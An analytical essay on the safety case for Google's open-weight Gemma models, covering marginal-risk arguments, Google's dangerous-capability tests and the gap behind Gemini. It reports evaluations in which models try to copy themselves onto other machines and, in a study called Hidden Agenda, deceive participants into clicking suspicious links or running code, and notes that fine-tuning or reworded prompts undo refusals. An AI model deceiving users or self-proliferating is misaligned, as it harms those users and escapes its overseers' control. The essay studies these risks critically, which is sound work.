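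Chinese developers have continued to release open models since then. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how Z.AI, a Chinese company that co-wrote the framework, released GLM-5.3. Because of the model's possible harmful uses, Z.AI first let selected security partners test it, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Google said in 2024 that it might explore this kind of staggered release, but it published the weights of the first four Gemma 4 models on launch day.

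Tse and colleagues also support lighter checks, such as simplified evaluations, for open models that are much less capable than the best hosted models, which is close to Google's view of what is proportionate. But they add that small increases in risk can compound across releases, and they want developers to judge an open model by what a well-resourced person could make it do through fine-tuning.

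The large Chinese models are poor substitutes for Gemma for someone who wants to do harm with only an ordinary computer. The seven entries have between 744 billion and 1.6 trillion weights, roughly 24 to 52 times as many as Gemma 4 31B. Even compressed to four bits per weight, the smallest would need about 370 gigabytes of memory, compared with 19.2 for Gemma. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. A skilled developer with one machine can fine-tune a small model like Gemma and share the altered version with people who could not have made it themselves.

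Google advertised Gemma 3 at launch as "the most capable model you can run on a single GPU or TPU", meaning a single AI chip. If that was true, someone with only one chip had no better model to switch to, so the larger open models in Google's safety argument were mostly irrelevant to them.

People can rent computing power, and many companies offer large open models as an online service, which weakens the objection but does not remove it. Renting costs money and usually requires an account. A hosting company also knows which model its customers use and, as Kapoor and colleagues suggest, could work with the developer to monitor that use. Someone running Gemma at home avoids the rental fee, the account and the monitoring.

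Gemma may also spread further than a stronger model because people trust Google. A school or small business that would hesitate to install a model from an unfamiliar company may accept one from Google, and Gemma has passed a billion downloads. For accidental harm, wide use matters more than whether alternatives exist, because, as Williams and colleagues argue, the harm is likely to grow with the number of users. For example, Gemma generated false allegations against a US senator without a malicious user, and the existence of a stronger Chinese model does not reduce that harm.

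The marginal risk argument is fairly convincing for governments and well-funded criminal groups, which can run the largest open models and so have little need for Gemma. It is much weaker for individuals with modest equipment, and it hardly applies to accidents.

Google could make the better argument that Gemma is not capable enough to help much with severe harm, whatever else people can download. That argument would not get easier to make each time a competitor released a dangerous model. But it needs direct evidence from tests, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) explains that a worst-case assessment of an open model has to include malicious fine-tuning, because anyone can alter the model.

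## What tests for dangerous capabilities has Google published for Gemma?

Google published detailed test results on Gemma 2's dangerous capabilities in 2024 and a brief conclusion about one risk for Gemma 3 in 2025. Its technical report and model card for Gemma 4 contain no such results. Gemma 4 is much more capable than Gemma 2, so the public evidence has decreased as the models have improved.

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do something harmful, such as break into a server, while a content-safety test measures whether it will go along with a harmful request. A model that refuses every such request passes the content-safety test, even if it is capable of doing the harm. The difference matters a lot for Gemma because Google has kept publishing content-safety results for each generation, and those results describe the behavior that fine-tuning can most easily undo.

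### The tests Google ran on Gemma 2

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed many of the tests and described them in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). Some are automated tasks, in which a computer checks whether the model has reached a goal. These cover hacking and "self-proliferation", an AI agent's ability to set up copies of itself on other machines and obtain the computing power to keep them running. Other tests measure persuasion and deception by having people talk to the model.

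Google DeepMind used these tests on Gemma 2 and also examined its knowledge of CBRN threats. It tested the instruction-tuned version, which was trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and ran most of the tests only on the largest size, 27B. The table compares Gemma with two Gemini models of the time.

| Test | Gemma 2 27B | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
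| InterCode-CTF hacking challenges solved | 34 of 76 | 28 of 76 | 62 of 76 |
| Google's in-house hacking challenges solved | 1 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 4 of 13 |
| Hack the Box challenges solved | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Self-proliferation tasks completed end to end | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Self-proliferation milestones reached | 22 of 45 | 16 of 45 | 25 of 45 |
| Expert help needed to complete all ten tasks | 12,462 bits | 13,026 bits | 11,046 bits |

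The hacking tests are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a simulated server and retrieve secret information. InterCode-CTF is the easiest set. CodeGemma 7B, an earlier Gemma model for programming, solved 12 of its challenges, and Gemma 2 27B solved almost three times as many. Google left out the challenges that need internet access, so these figures can't be compared with results that others have published for other models.

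The harder sets are too small to reveal much. Suppose a model could solve one in ten challenges of this difficulty. It would still have about a one in four chance of solving none out of 13:

0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25

The two Gemini models also failed every Hack the Box challenge, so that set could not distinguish a weak model from a moderately capable one.

Google also gave the models five sets of multiple-choice questions about security flaws in code. Gemma 2 27B scored between 50% and 72%. On SecretPatch, where it did best, it beat Gemini 1.5 Pro by five points and came within two points of Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Google described Gemma's results on three of the other sets as close to chance, like those of earlier models, so a lead over Gemini on those sets means little.

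**Self-proliferation.** Gemma 2 27B completed none of the ten tasks from start to finish, not even the easiest, which was to install a Bitcoin wallet. Another task was to set up an open-source language model on a cloud server.

None of the three models completed a task, so the testers used two finer measures. They divided the tasks into 45 milestones and tested the model on each one separately. Gemma reached 22, including every milestone of one task, but it could not complete that task by itself. The testers also estimated how much information, in bits, an expert would have to supply for the model to succeed. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options. By this measure, Gemma needed about 4% less help than Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 13% more than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Measures like these are more useful than a simple pass or fail because they can give a warning before a model completes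 any task.

Google tested Gemma's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. It used its own multiple-choice questions for biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and questions from outside researchers for chemical hazards. It concluded that Gemma's knowledge in these domains "is low" and published no scores.

### Could Gemma 2 manipulate people?

Google recruited people for four persuasion studies through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

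In *Charm Offensive*, participants and the model played two old friends catching up after a long time. Afterwards, 80% of participants reported a personal connection with Gemma 2 27B and 75% wanted to speak to it again, compared with 69% and 65% for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Gemma did about as well as Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Google called Gemma "an excellent conversationalist". The sample was only 100 people. Even if all of them talked to each model, a result of 75% would have a margin of error of about eight points either way, so the small differences between Gemma and Gemini 1.5 Pro are not meaningful.

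*Hidden Agenda* tested deception. Participants believed they were talking to a chatbot that would help them learn something new, but the model had a secret goal. Gemma persuaded 34% of them to click a suspicious link, 9% to find a researcher's email address and 11% to run unreadable code in their browser. The Gemini models had broadly similar success. Google suggested that participants complied partly because they trusted a study on Prolific, which seems right. The published results also lack a human comparison, so they do not show whether Gemma was any better than a human scammer.

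In *Money Talks*, participants received a £20 bonus and the model tried to talk them into giving some of it to charity. A comparison group decided how much to give without talking to a chatbot. The average donation in each group was between £2.61 and £4.10, and Google found no significant difference between the groups.

*Web of Lies* used simple factual questions, such as whether Italy or Mexico had tomatoes first. The model argued for the right answer in half of the conversations and for the wrong answer in the other half. When Gemma argued for the right answer, it moved people's beliefs towards that answer by 18 percentage points on average, about as much as a human persuader did. When it argued for the wrong answer, it had no measurable effect, while human persuaders moved people 23 points away from the truth.

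Participants therefore found Gemma 2 likeable, but it was bad at making them believe false things. That is reassuring, though the conversations were short and probably covered topics few participants cared about. A fraudster who spends weeks on one victim relies more on rapport, which Gemma 2 was good at building.

Google did not say what score on any of these tests would have stopped the release. The framework's first version was already public, but the Gemma 2 report does not connect the results to a CCL. It shows how Gemma compared with Gemini, but not how close Gemma was to a level Google would have considered dangerous.

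### What Google has published since

The next table shows what the main technical reports contain. For Gemma 3n, the version for phones, it shows what the model card contains.

| Risk | Gemma 2 (2024) | Gemma 3 (March 2025) | Gemma 3n (mid-2025) | Gemma 4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking content policies | Fewer violations than before, no rate | Low, no rate | Minimal, no rate | Minimal, no rate |
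| CBRN knowledge | Low, no scores | Low, no scores | No result | No result |
| Hacking | Scores | No result | No result | No result |
| Finding flaws in code | Scores | No result | No result | No result |
| Self-proliferation | Scores | No result | No result | No result |
| Persuasion | Scores | No result | No result | No result |

The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) has one short paragraph on dangerous capabilities. Because the model had become better at science and mathematics, the team tested its CBRN knowledge with the same kinds of multiple-choice questions as before, and again concluded that this knowledge was low. The paragraph leaves out the number of questions, the scores, how experts or other models did, and which model sizes the team tested.

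In the launch post, Farabet and Warkentin made the tests sound more ambitious, describing them as "focused on its potential for misuse in creating harmful substances". These are probably the same tests, since the technical report describes no others that would fit. A quiz measures only part of what someone would need to make a weapon, because they would also have to obtain materials, carry out the work and fix what went wrong. A model that does badly on the quiz probably can't help much with the rest, so a low score is a reasonable basis for Google's verdict of low risk. A high score would have been harder to interpret, and Google would have needed tests of practical help.

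Google DeepMind's *gemma 3n E4B it* (2025), the model card for the larger of the two Gemma 3n models, gives the fullest account of how Google tests content safety. Several teams tried to make the model break policies on child safety, harassment, violence, hate speech and bias. Staff from outside the development team then ran "assurance evaluations". They kept their prompts secret from the developers, so that nobody could train the model to pass, and reported notable results to Google's Responsibility & Safety Council before the release.

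This arrangement is sensible, but its main weakness, acknowledged in the card, is that most of the prompts were in English, although the training data covered more than 140 languages. The card reports no tests of CBRN knowledge, hacking or autonomy, and Google's *Announcing Gemma 3n preview* mentions only "rigorous safety evaluations". The omission matters less for Gemma 3n than for the larger Gemma models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions with four options each, the two 3n models scored about 24% and 25%, no better than guessing.

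**Gemma 4.** The safety section of the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* covers only content safety. It reports large improvements over Gemma 3 in every category and few refusals of harmless requests. Google DeepMind makes the same claims in the model card. Neither document gives a violation rate or a result for any other row of the table. The safety paragraph on the product page refers to "infrastructure security protocols", which concern how Google protects its systems, not what the model can do.

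Google has never published a violation rate for these internal tests, but it did publish other content-safety figures for Gemma 2. In safety comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-4o, human raters preferred Gemma 2 27B's answers about 50% of the time and GPT-4o's about 40%. The older Gemma 1.1 7B won 37% of its comparisons and lost 52%. On RealToxicity, a public benchmark on which lower scores are better, Gemma 2 27B scored 8.84, slightly worse than the older model's 8.04. These results are more informative than "minimal policy violations" because readers can see where the model improved and where it did not.

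### Not published, or not done?

Google probably never ran the hacking, self-proliferation and persuasion tests on Gemma 3, or at least not in full. The missing results alone do not prove this, but the Gemma 3 technical report comes close to confirming it. The team wrote that it "prioritised a streamlined set of evaluations", relying on the launch post's argument that tests of stronger models often cover weaker ones. It kept "in-depth dangerous capability assessments" for models that might pose a heightened risk, and CBRN knowledge was the only such case it named.

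Gemma 4 is harder to judge. The Gemma 3 team explained which tests it had cut back and why, then wrote about balancing "development speed with targeted safety testing" while upholding the framework's commitments. The Gemma 4 report repeats that sentence almost word for word but leaves out the explanation.

Google may have tested Gemma more than it has published. The company claims that Gemma 4 undergoes the same safety evaluations as Gemini, and Gemini's include tests for dangerous capabilities. Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, told Axios in July 2026 that Google had not yet reached a critical capability level, citing evaluations that it runs throughout development (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026). She also said that Google would not launch a model that reached such a level without suitable safeguards. But King was talking about Google's models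 in general and did not mention any results for Gemma.

Google's reason for testing Gemma 3 applies much more strongly to Gemma 4. Between Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 27B, scores rose from 34.3% to 42.4% on GPQA Diamond and from 55.6% to 89% on MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Google considered gains of that kind large enough to justify a CBRN test. Gemma 4 31B then scored 84.3% on GPQA Diamond, about twice Gemma 3 27B's score. Even Gemma 4 E2B, which runs on a phone, scored 43.4%, slightly above Gemma 3 27B. Part of the gain comes from step-by-step reasoning, which a person with bad intentions can also use.

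Google probably ran at least a CBRN knowledge test on Gemma 4, since it ran one on Gemma 3. If it did, the result may no longer have been "low", because a model that answers most graduate-level science questions correctly is likely to know a fair amount about hazardous chemistry and biology too. A high score would not by itself make the release unsafe, but Google would have to explain why the model still could not give much practical help. If Google did not run the test, it departed from its own reasoning of a year earlier. In either case, readers need more information than Google has published.

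Secrecy is a weak reason for leaving out the scores. Publishing the CBRN questions might spread dangerous information and would let developers train their models on the answers, but publishing a percentage does neither. Google also published its hacking scores for Gemma 2 without any apparent harm.

Because Gemma's weights are open, outsiders could run some of the missing tests. Google has released its in-house hacking challenges, so a researcher with suitable hardware could run them on Gemma 4 31B and compare the result with Gemma 2's score of 1 out of 13. The comparison would be imperfect, because solutions may have appeared online before January 2025, when Gemma 4's training data ends. Outsiders cannot repeat the CBRN test in the same way, because Google's question set is internal.

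### What a low score shows about an open model

A test of the released model is a test of one version with one set of tools. People who download the weights can change both. Write s(M, t) for the score of model M with tools t, and f(M) for the model after fine-tuning. If the tester used tools t₀, then:

s(M, t₀) ≤ the highest value of s(f(M), t) that anyone can reach

A published test score is a minimum for what the model can do in other people's hands, because an attacker can always leave the model unchanged and copy the tester's tools. The risk depends on the most an attacker could get the model to do, so a developer needs a maximum to argue that a release is safe. Setting that maximum requires evidence about how much fine-tuning and better tools would add.

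Google's own work with Gemma shows that they can add a little or a lot. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) covers a family of medical models built on Gemma 3, and its authors fine-tuned the 4B version further on several tasks:

- At sorting images of tissue samples, its score rose from 32.8 to 94.5.
- At detecting collapsed lungs on X-rays, its accuracy rose from 85.9% to 87.8%.
- At writing reports on chest X-rays, its score rose from 29.5 to 30.3.

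The first score of 32.8 badly understated what the model could do after a single pass through the training examples. Part of the improvement probably came from learning how the dataset labels its images, which is easier than acquiring a new skill, but such easy gains would help an attacker as much as a hospital.

A model's scores also depend on the tools it can use. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, Gemma 4 31B scored 19.5% alone and 26.5% with web search. Search nearly doubled the 26B model's score, from 8.7% to 17.2%. Tools keep improving after a model is published, so its score from release day can become too low even if no one retrains it.

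Refusals can also hide ability. *TxGemma* (Wang, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2025) describes a drug-discovery model built on Gemma 2 that declined to explain its predictions about clinical trials, but complied when the researchers changed the prompt so that it gave its reasoning before its answer. That request was harmless, but the same thing can happen in a test for dangerous capabilities. Google ran its tests on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, and if those models refused any questions, the scores would understate their knowledge. Google also publishes the pre-trained versions, which have had no safety tuning.

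Low scores are still useful evidence, because a large shortfall is harder to make up than a small one. Gemma 2 27B could not install a Bitcoin wallet, and fine-tuning it on a graphics card with a few hundred examples would not have turned it into an agent that spreads by itself. Fine-tuning for a dangerous task also requires suitable training data, which may be difficult to find or dangerous to produce. Gemma 2's results were low enough, at least on the long tasks, to support its release despite these gaps in the method. This reasoning doesn't extend to Gemma 4, which is far better than Gemma 3 at command-line work.

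The direct solution is to fine-tune the model for harmful tasks before release, give it good tools and test it, as OpenAI did with its open-weight gpt-oss models. The reports on Gemma 2, 3 and 4 contain no such test. The developer would still have to guess how much effort a real attacker would make, but it could report the computing power and data it used so that readers could judge whether that was enough.

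### Gemma models for biology and medicine

Google itself fine-tunes Gemma on biological, chemical and medical data and publishes the resulting weights, so a test of the original model may not cover what the specialised versions can do.

TxGemma, which Google released in 2025, is the clearest example. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 2 on about seven million examples about drugs, proteins, genes and diseases. The 27B chat version did about 30% better than ordinary Gemma 2 27B on the typical drug-development task, and it lost less than two points on a broad test of general knowledge. When the team trained both models further to predict harmful side effects in clinical trials, TxGemma matched Gemma 2 with less than a tenth of the training data.

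Some of these abilities could be misused. TxGemma predicts whether a molecule is toxic, which helps chemists discard dangerous drug candidates early but could also help someone who wants a toxic molecule. The added risk may be small, because other software does the same job. MolE, a model designed specifically for small molecules, was slightly more accurate than TxGemma at predicting lethal doses. Confirming that the added risk is small would require comparing TxGemma with such software on the particular tasks that would matter to an attacker.

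Wang and colleagues write that they ran TxGemma through "assurance evaluations, as done for Gemma-3", to verify that it follows Google's safety policies, but they do not give the results there. Gemma 3's evaluations included the CBRN quiz, so TxGemma may have taken it too, but the stated purpose suggests that the evaluations checked the content of its responses. Such a check would suit the chat versions but would reveal little about the prediction versions, which mostly choose between set answers or estimate a number.

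MedGemma raises less concern. The 27B version scored 87.7% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, compared with 74.9% for Gemma 3 27B, although MedGemma had extra computing time for each answer. Most of what it learned concerns diagnosis and medical images. On a short test of virology, the subject closest to biological weapons, it scored 53.6%, barely above Gemma 3's 51.2%. But even Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 56%, so the test may be too crude to detect an improvement. The *MedGemma Technical Report* gives results for medical and general ability but none for tests of misuse.

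Google has continued to release models of this kind. *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* (Azizi and Perozzi, October 2025) announced a 27B open model for analysing single cells. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 4B model that also processes three-dimensional scans. CellGemma followed in December 2026. According to Razzaq, Google trained it on more than 564 million cell states, and the treatments it covers include drugs, signalling proteins and gene edits.

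Razzaq reports accuracy results for CellGemma, which vary widely. Google measured how closely predicted changes in gene activity matched the real ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. CellGemma's best score was 0.76, against 0.56 for a simple method that predicts the average response. Its worst was 0.15, against 0.13 for the simple method. At the lower end of this range, the model would be of little use to an attacker or anyone else.

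Since CellGemma is not a chatbot, a relevant safety test would measure whether it predicts harmful effects on cells better than biologists' existing tools. Google could run that comparison before a release with much the same methods it uses to measure accuracy on helpful drugs.

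## How far behind Gemini is Gemma, and is the gap a safety policy?

Gemma 4 31B, which Google released in April 2026, did about as well on difficult science questions as the best Gemini model of a year earlier. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis suggested in 2024 that delaying open models by about a year could make them safer. However, Google has never committed to a delay, and the gap also has practical causes. Google lacks the computing power to train two flagship models at once, and it makes small models partly by copying the abilities of large ones, which have to exist first.

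### What Hassabis has said about a delay

Hassabis has worried publicly about open models for as long as Gemma has existed. Around the time of the first Gemma release, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Demis Hassabis — Scaling, superhuman AIs, AlphaZero atop LLMs, AlphaFold*, that he had not heard a convincing answer to how to stop criminals or hostile states from repurposing an open general-purpose model. He raised the same question a year later in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), while calling Google a "huge proponent" of open source. He expected companies to build powerful agents because they would be useful, and thought such agents would also be more dangerous in the wrong hands.

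Hassabis offered a partial answer in August 2024, in the Google DeepMind podcast episode *Unreasonably Effective AI with Demis Hassabis* (2024), with the mathematician Hannah Fry. He called an open release a "one-way door" and suggested that laboratories should perhaps publish only models about a year behind the frontier. He thought Google DeepMind would probably take this approach, and its Gemma releases already came close to it.

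A year's delay has advantages. Google can watch how people misuse a hosted model while it can still block them, and then decide whether to release an equally capable open model. Other people get time to prepare. The delay also supports Google's argument for Gemma 3, that it can learn much of what it needs to know about a weaker model by thoroughly testing a stronger one. That argument fails if the open model is Google's strongest.

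In the same conversation, Hassabis said he thought openness was fine for the models of the day but expected it to become dangerous in two to four years, or once models could act more independently. The two-year mark passed in August 2026, and Gemma models have become much better agents. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* lists scores of 86.4% for Gemma 4 31B and 6.6% for Gemma 3 27B on the retail part of Tau2, which tests how well models handle customer-service requests. By Hassabis's estimate, the period in which a delay matters has probably begun.

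His more recent remarks are weaker evidence of a policy. In an April 2026 podcast interview transcribed by Versolexis, he expected open models to be "probably one step back from the absolute frontier", because outside developers need about six months to work out and rebuild the newest ideas. This forecast of how quickly others will catch up with the leading laboratories does not limit what Google may publish.

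Neither the four versions of the Frontier Safety Framework nor the technical reports on the four generations of Gemma set a minimum gap between Gemma and Gemini. Hassabis's suggestion was informal, and he no longer runs the laboratory. In the summer of 2026 he became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, according to Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. His successors could shorten the gap without breaking any published promise.

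The framework gives Google one indirect reason to keep the gap, because a Gemma model with general abilities close to those of the best Gemini model would count as a frontier model and need a full risk assessment.

### Practical reasons for the gap

Hassabis explained Google's open-model strategy most fully in *How to Build the Future* (2026), an interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator. He said nobody has enough spare computing power to build two frontier models of the largest size. Google sells access to Gemini, so it has an obvious reason to use its largest training runs for Gemini and keep Gemma small.

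The way Google makes small models also adds a delay, because Google distils them from a larger "teacher" model and cannot start until it has a good one. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes this process for the smaller Gemini models. At each point in a training text, the teacher gives a probability to every token that could come next, and the team stores only a limited number of these to save space. The small model then trains to match the stored probabilities, which contain more information than the single token that actually came next.

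Hassabis said that Gemma 4 uses many of the same techniques. Google assumes that a leading model's abilities will reach its smallest models six months to a year later, and he saw no sign yet of a theoretical limit to how much a small model can hold. If he is right, Gemma's size will delay its gains in ability but won't limit how far they can go.

He gave a separate reason for opening the smallest models. Google wants to run them on Android phones, glasses and robots, and he said "they're vulnerable anyway once you put them out on the surfaces". A phone that runs a model without an internet connection has to contain the weights, so a skilled owner may be able to extract them. If one person posts the file online, anyone can download it. Google therefore decided to publish these models itself.

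This is a good argument for publishing a model that Google has already decided to put on phones. It does not show that the model is safe, so Google has to settle that before the phones ship. Publication also gives people more than they could extract from a phone, which would normally contain only the finished version of Gemma and not the pre-trained one.

The argument also covers only part of the family. Hassabis limited it to the "nano size level", which fits Gemma 4 E2B and perhaps E4B. Gemma 4 31B is too large for an ordinary phone even when compressed. Google could have kept that model on its own servers, leaving no copy on a device for anyone to extract.

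Google also has commercial reasons for putting models on phones. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) points out that a company pays nothing for the computing behind each extra request when the model runs on users' own hardware. He adds that the newest features need more memory and processing power than most Android phones have.

Competition pushes Google to narrow the gap. In the Y Combinator interview, Hassabis acknowledged that Chinese developers lead in open models, and he thought it important that Western ones be available too. He wants Gemma to be the best model family for its size. A strict one-year delay would sometimes force Google to hold back a model while a competitor published a better one, and he did not indicate that Google would accept that.

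Together, these statements suggest that the gap results mainly from Gemma's size and Google's business, though safety may be one reason Google is comfortable with it. This matters because commercial reasons can change quickly. If Google found a cheaper way to train small models, or if Chinese competitors pulled further ahead, Google would have good reasons to publish stronger models sooner and no rule requiring it to wait.

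### The gap in months

A simple way to measure the gap is to find the first Gemini model that did about as well as a given Gemma model and count the months between their releases.

| Gemma model | Released | Roughly comparable Gemini model | First available | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | February 2024 | About 5 months |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | About 13 months |
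| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | About 12 months |

**Gemma 4** matches a Gemini model more closely than any other Gemma generation does. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, Google reported a score of 84.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro when it launched on 25 March 2025. Gemma 4 31B scored 84.3%, a difference of less than one question. On the much harder Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini scored 18.8% and Gemma 19.5%.

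Gemma may be slightly further ahead in programming. It scored 80.0% on version 6 of LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems, while the Gemini Team reports 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two teams may have used different problems, because LiveCodeBench adds new ones over time so that models cannot have seen the answers in training. A six-point lead is too small to mean much given that uncertainty.

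**Gemma 3.** Google's technical report described Gemma 3 27B as comparable to Gemini 1.5 Pro across benchmarks. That is fair, but the size of the gap depends on the version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google kept improving after its first release. Gemma 3 scored 42.4% on GPQA Diamond, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored in the 40s in the first half of 2024 and close to 60% by that September. The two were about level on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, at 29.1% for Gemma 3 and 30.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, though the question sets may again differ.

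The five-month figure for Gemma 2 is the least reliable in the table. It rests on Google's own hacking tests, in which Gemma 2 27B solved slightly more of the easiest challenges than Gemini 1.0 Ultra and far fewer than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemma 2 had not caught up with Ultra on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where it scored about 75% and Ultra scored about 84%.

The smallest models are further behind. Gemma 4 E4B scored 58.6% on GPQA Diamond, about the same as Gemini 1.5 Pro in September 2024. That gap of about 18 months is longer than the six months to a year that Hassabis gave for tiny models. But the gap depends on the task. E4B did much better than Gemini 1.5 Pro in programming, at 52.0%, helped by its ability to reason step by step before answering.

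The gap in months also doesn't measure how much better the newest Gemini is. When Google released Gemma 4, it had already published results for Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.9% on GPQA Diamond, only about eight points more than Gemma 4 31B, but the test's 100% maximum left little room for a larger lead. On Humanity's Last Exam, which left more room, it scored 37.5%, almost twice Gemma's score.

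Human voters notice even less of a difference between open and hosted models. On Arena in June 2026, the top hosted model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had 57 points more than Gemma 4 31B. Under Arena's scoring formula, voters would prefer Claude's answer about 58% of the time:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−57/400)) ≈ 0.58

Most questions that people ask on Arena do not need the strongest model, so this says little about hacking or biology.

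Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in August 2025 that the best models able to run on one high-end gaming graphics card matched the overall frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. A compressed Gemma 4 31B fits on such a card, so a 12-month gap is at the long end of that range. In October 2025, Epoch estimated that the best open-weight models of any size lagged by only about three months on average. Both estimates predate Gemma 4 and compare open models with the best hosted model from any company, but they suggest that much of Gemma's gap comes from its size.

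The gap is also smallest on release day and grows until the next Gemma release. In December 2026 Google's leading public model is Gemini 4, and its newest general-purpose Gemma generation is still Gemma 4. The shared number doesn't mean the two are equally capable. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* describes Gemma 4 as a product of the research and training infrastructure behind Gemini 3. Gemma 4's scores are closer to those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Google's best open model is about as capable as its best hosted model was more than 20 months ago. Releasing a stronger Gemma could immediately cut that lag by a year or more.

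### What Gemini's alerts in 2025 imply for Gemma 4

The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro raises a hard question for Google, because that model set off one of the framework's alarms.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach a CCL in any area, according to *Gemini 2.5*. But it crossed the alert threshold for cyber uplift level 1. Google thought a later version might reach that CCL within months and sped up its work on safeguards.

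In August 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers. It also crossed the alert threshold for help with CBRN weapons. Google judged that the model's technical knowledge was good enough, for some scenarios and stages of the work, to justify an early warning.

If Gemma 4 31B is about as capable as Gemini 2.5 Pro, it might have crossed the cyber threshold too. Google hasn't published a result that would settle this, so outsiders have to reason from general benchmarks, which are a poor guide.

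The two models match on benchmarks that mostly consist of short, self-contained problems. A real attack takes many steps, and the attacker has to notice mistakes and recover from them. A closer comparison would use SWE-bench Verified, in which a model fixes bugs in real software projects. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.2% on it, but the Gemma 4 report gives no score.

Small models also tend to know fewer obscure facts than large ones, even when they reason equally well. Someone can answer a difficult chemistry question by reasoning from general principles, but planning a weapon also requires practical details that cannot be worked out that way. Distillation and extra training on mathematics and programming may have improved Gemma's benchmark scores more than its knowledge of such details. Google's filtering of the training data could also have reduced that knowledge.

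Other considerations suggest a higher risk. The Gemini Team found that Gemini 2.5's scores in mathematics, programming and science rose when the model had a larger "thinking budget", the number of tokens it may use to reason before it answers. Google controls that budget on its own servers, but people who run Gemma can let it reason for as long as the model allows, start many attempts at once and keep the best one. Google had reported no CBRN alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that spent more computation on each answer, later triggered one.

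Gemma 4 31B would quite plausibly have crossed the cyber alert threshold, but it seems less likely to have crossed the CBRN threshold. Deep Think was clearly the stronger model, scoring 34.8% on Humanity's Last Exam against Gemma's 19.5%, and 87.6% on LiveCodeBench. Both judgements about the thresholds are uncertain.

Crossing an alert threshold would not have made the release unacceptable, and Google released both Gemini models even though they had crossed one. Google also has a strong argument that Gemma 4 is below the CCLs themselves. Helen King said that no Google model had reached a CCL by July 2026. If she is right, an open model that performs like the best Gemini of early 2025 very probably had not either.

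For Gemma, though, Google would have had to finish its response to any alert before the release. The delay between the two families gave it time to do so. Google knew in 2025 that a model at this level could set off a cyber alert, and it did not release Gemma 4 until April 2026, so it had time to run the same hacking tests on Gemma and report the scores.

### Why a fixed delay does not limit the risk

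Suppose Google did adopt a rule that Gemma must always stay 12 months behind Gemini. Write F(t) for the ability of the best Gemini model in month t, and G(t) for that of the best Gemma model:

G(t) = F(t − 12)

If Gemini reaches any given dangerous level, Gemma reaches it 12 months later. The rule therefore delays when people can download a model that dangerous, but it doesn't prevent them from doing so.

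Comparing the two models at a single moment can hide this. If ability doubled every six months, a 12-month delay would leave Gemma with a quarter of Gemini's ability. If ability doubled every three months, the same delay would leave Gemma with a sixteenth. Gemma would look much weaker and therefore safer, but its ability would be growing twice as fast, and it would still reach the dangerous level 12 months after Gemini.

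Hassabis seems to recognise the problem. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (July 2026), he warned that the abilities behind today's cyber risks could be in open models within 18 months, beyond any government's control. He thought the same could happen with far more serious biological and nuclear threats. He also stressed that the leading companies' future hosted models would pose risks.

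The value of a delay depends on how people use the time. In cybersecurity, a year could be very useful, because companies can use the stronger hosted model to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers have an open model that can find them. This works only if users install the repairs, and hospitals, factories and small businesses often run old software for years. Biological defences usually take longer. A government would struggle to develop, test and stockpile a new vaccine in 12 months, and it would first need to know which disease to prepare for.

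A delay also gives Google time to discover problems that its tests missed. If criminals began using a hosted Gemini model in an unexpected way, Google would have months to find out and could decide not to publish an equally capable Gemma. But this helps only if Google is willing to cancel or postpone the release.

The same weakness could affect regulation. Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026) proposed an American standards body that would test frontier models for dangerous abilities up to 30 days before release. The body would identify frontier models by their scores on a set of benchmarks, which it would update regularly as AI improved. The tests could apply to both open and hosted models, but models below the frontier would be exempt.

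If the body raised its thresholds as fast as the best models improved, a model that stayed a year behind would always be exempt. Gemma could match a Gemini model that had needed testing a year earlier and still not need testing itself. Exempting weaker models makes sense for a university or a start-up whose model can do little harm. To avoid exempting dangerous models as well, the body would need a second, fixed threshold based on what a model can help someone do.

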